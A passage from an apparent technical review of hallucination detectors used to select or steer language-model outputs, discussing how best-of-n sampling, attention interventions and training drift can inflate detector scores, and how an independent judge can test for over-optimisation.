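Every detector makes mistakes, and they matter more when it is used to choose between continuations. Sampling more candidates raises the chance that one is good, but also the chance that one is ungrounded and wrongly gets a high score. Suppose 2% of sampled chunks are ungrounded but get a very high score, perhaps because they copy a date range from the passage and attach it to the wrong claim, as in the ultrasound answer. With one sample per step, such a chunk appears 2% of the time. If such a chunk always beats the other candidates, one is chosen 15% of the time with eight samples and 73% of the time with 64.

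The score of a selected chunk is too optimistic because the software picked the chunk that scored highest, and part of any high score is luck. A threshold calibrated on ordinary responses will therefore let through too many errors in guided responses.

A continuation can also score well because it makes fewer new claims that could be wrong, as when the model refuses, stops early or repeats itself. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) steers a model's hidden states along the direction that a probe associates with ungrounded text, and measures how often the output is ungrounded and how often it repeats itself. Without the repetition measurement, steering that left the model stuck in a loop could appear successful.

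Methods that change the model's internals can also make the detector's score unreliable. *COMPASS* (2025) uses an attention-based detector to decide when to rescale the attention heads that draw on the passage. This avoids sampling extra candidates, and Chuang and colleagues had suggested a similar approach as a faster alternative to their own method. But rescaling attention changes the detector's inputs, so the score could improve even if the text stayed the same. Checking whether the intervention worked therefore requires a judge that reads the text.

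Training the model can also make a detector out of date. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on code. A probe fitted before training lost more accuracy than probes refitted along the way. Jia and colleagues keep the original weights and the critic frozen to avoid this, but their adapters modify the attention layers that the critic reads. If the scoring pass includes the adapter, the critic's inputs may drift during training. Comparing the critic's AUROC on fresh labels before and after training would show whether they did.

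An independent judge is the best protection, but it has to score the baseline too. Jia and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a second judge, Qwen2.5-7B, but only on their own system. Under this judge, 21.1% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 24.1% of Llama-2-13B's contained unsupported claims. For Llama-2-13B, the two judges differ by 3.6 points, slightly more than the system's improvement over MMOA-RAG under the first judge. The second evaluation therefore confirms the approximate rates but not the improvement.

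A developer can test for over-optimisation by generating responses with one, two, four, eight and sixteen candidates per step. A judge that shares neither the detector's training labels nor its model should then count the supported and unsupported claims in each set. If the detector's average score keeps rising after the judge's counts stop improving, the extra candidates are raising the score without making the responses better grounded.
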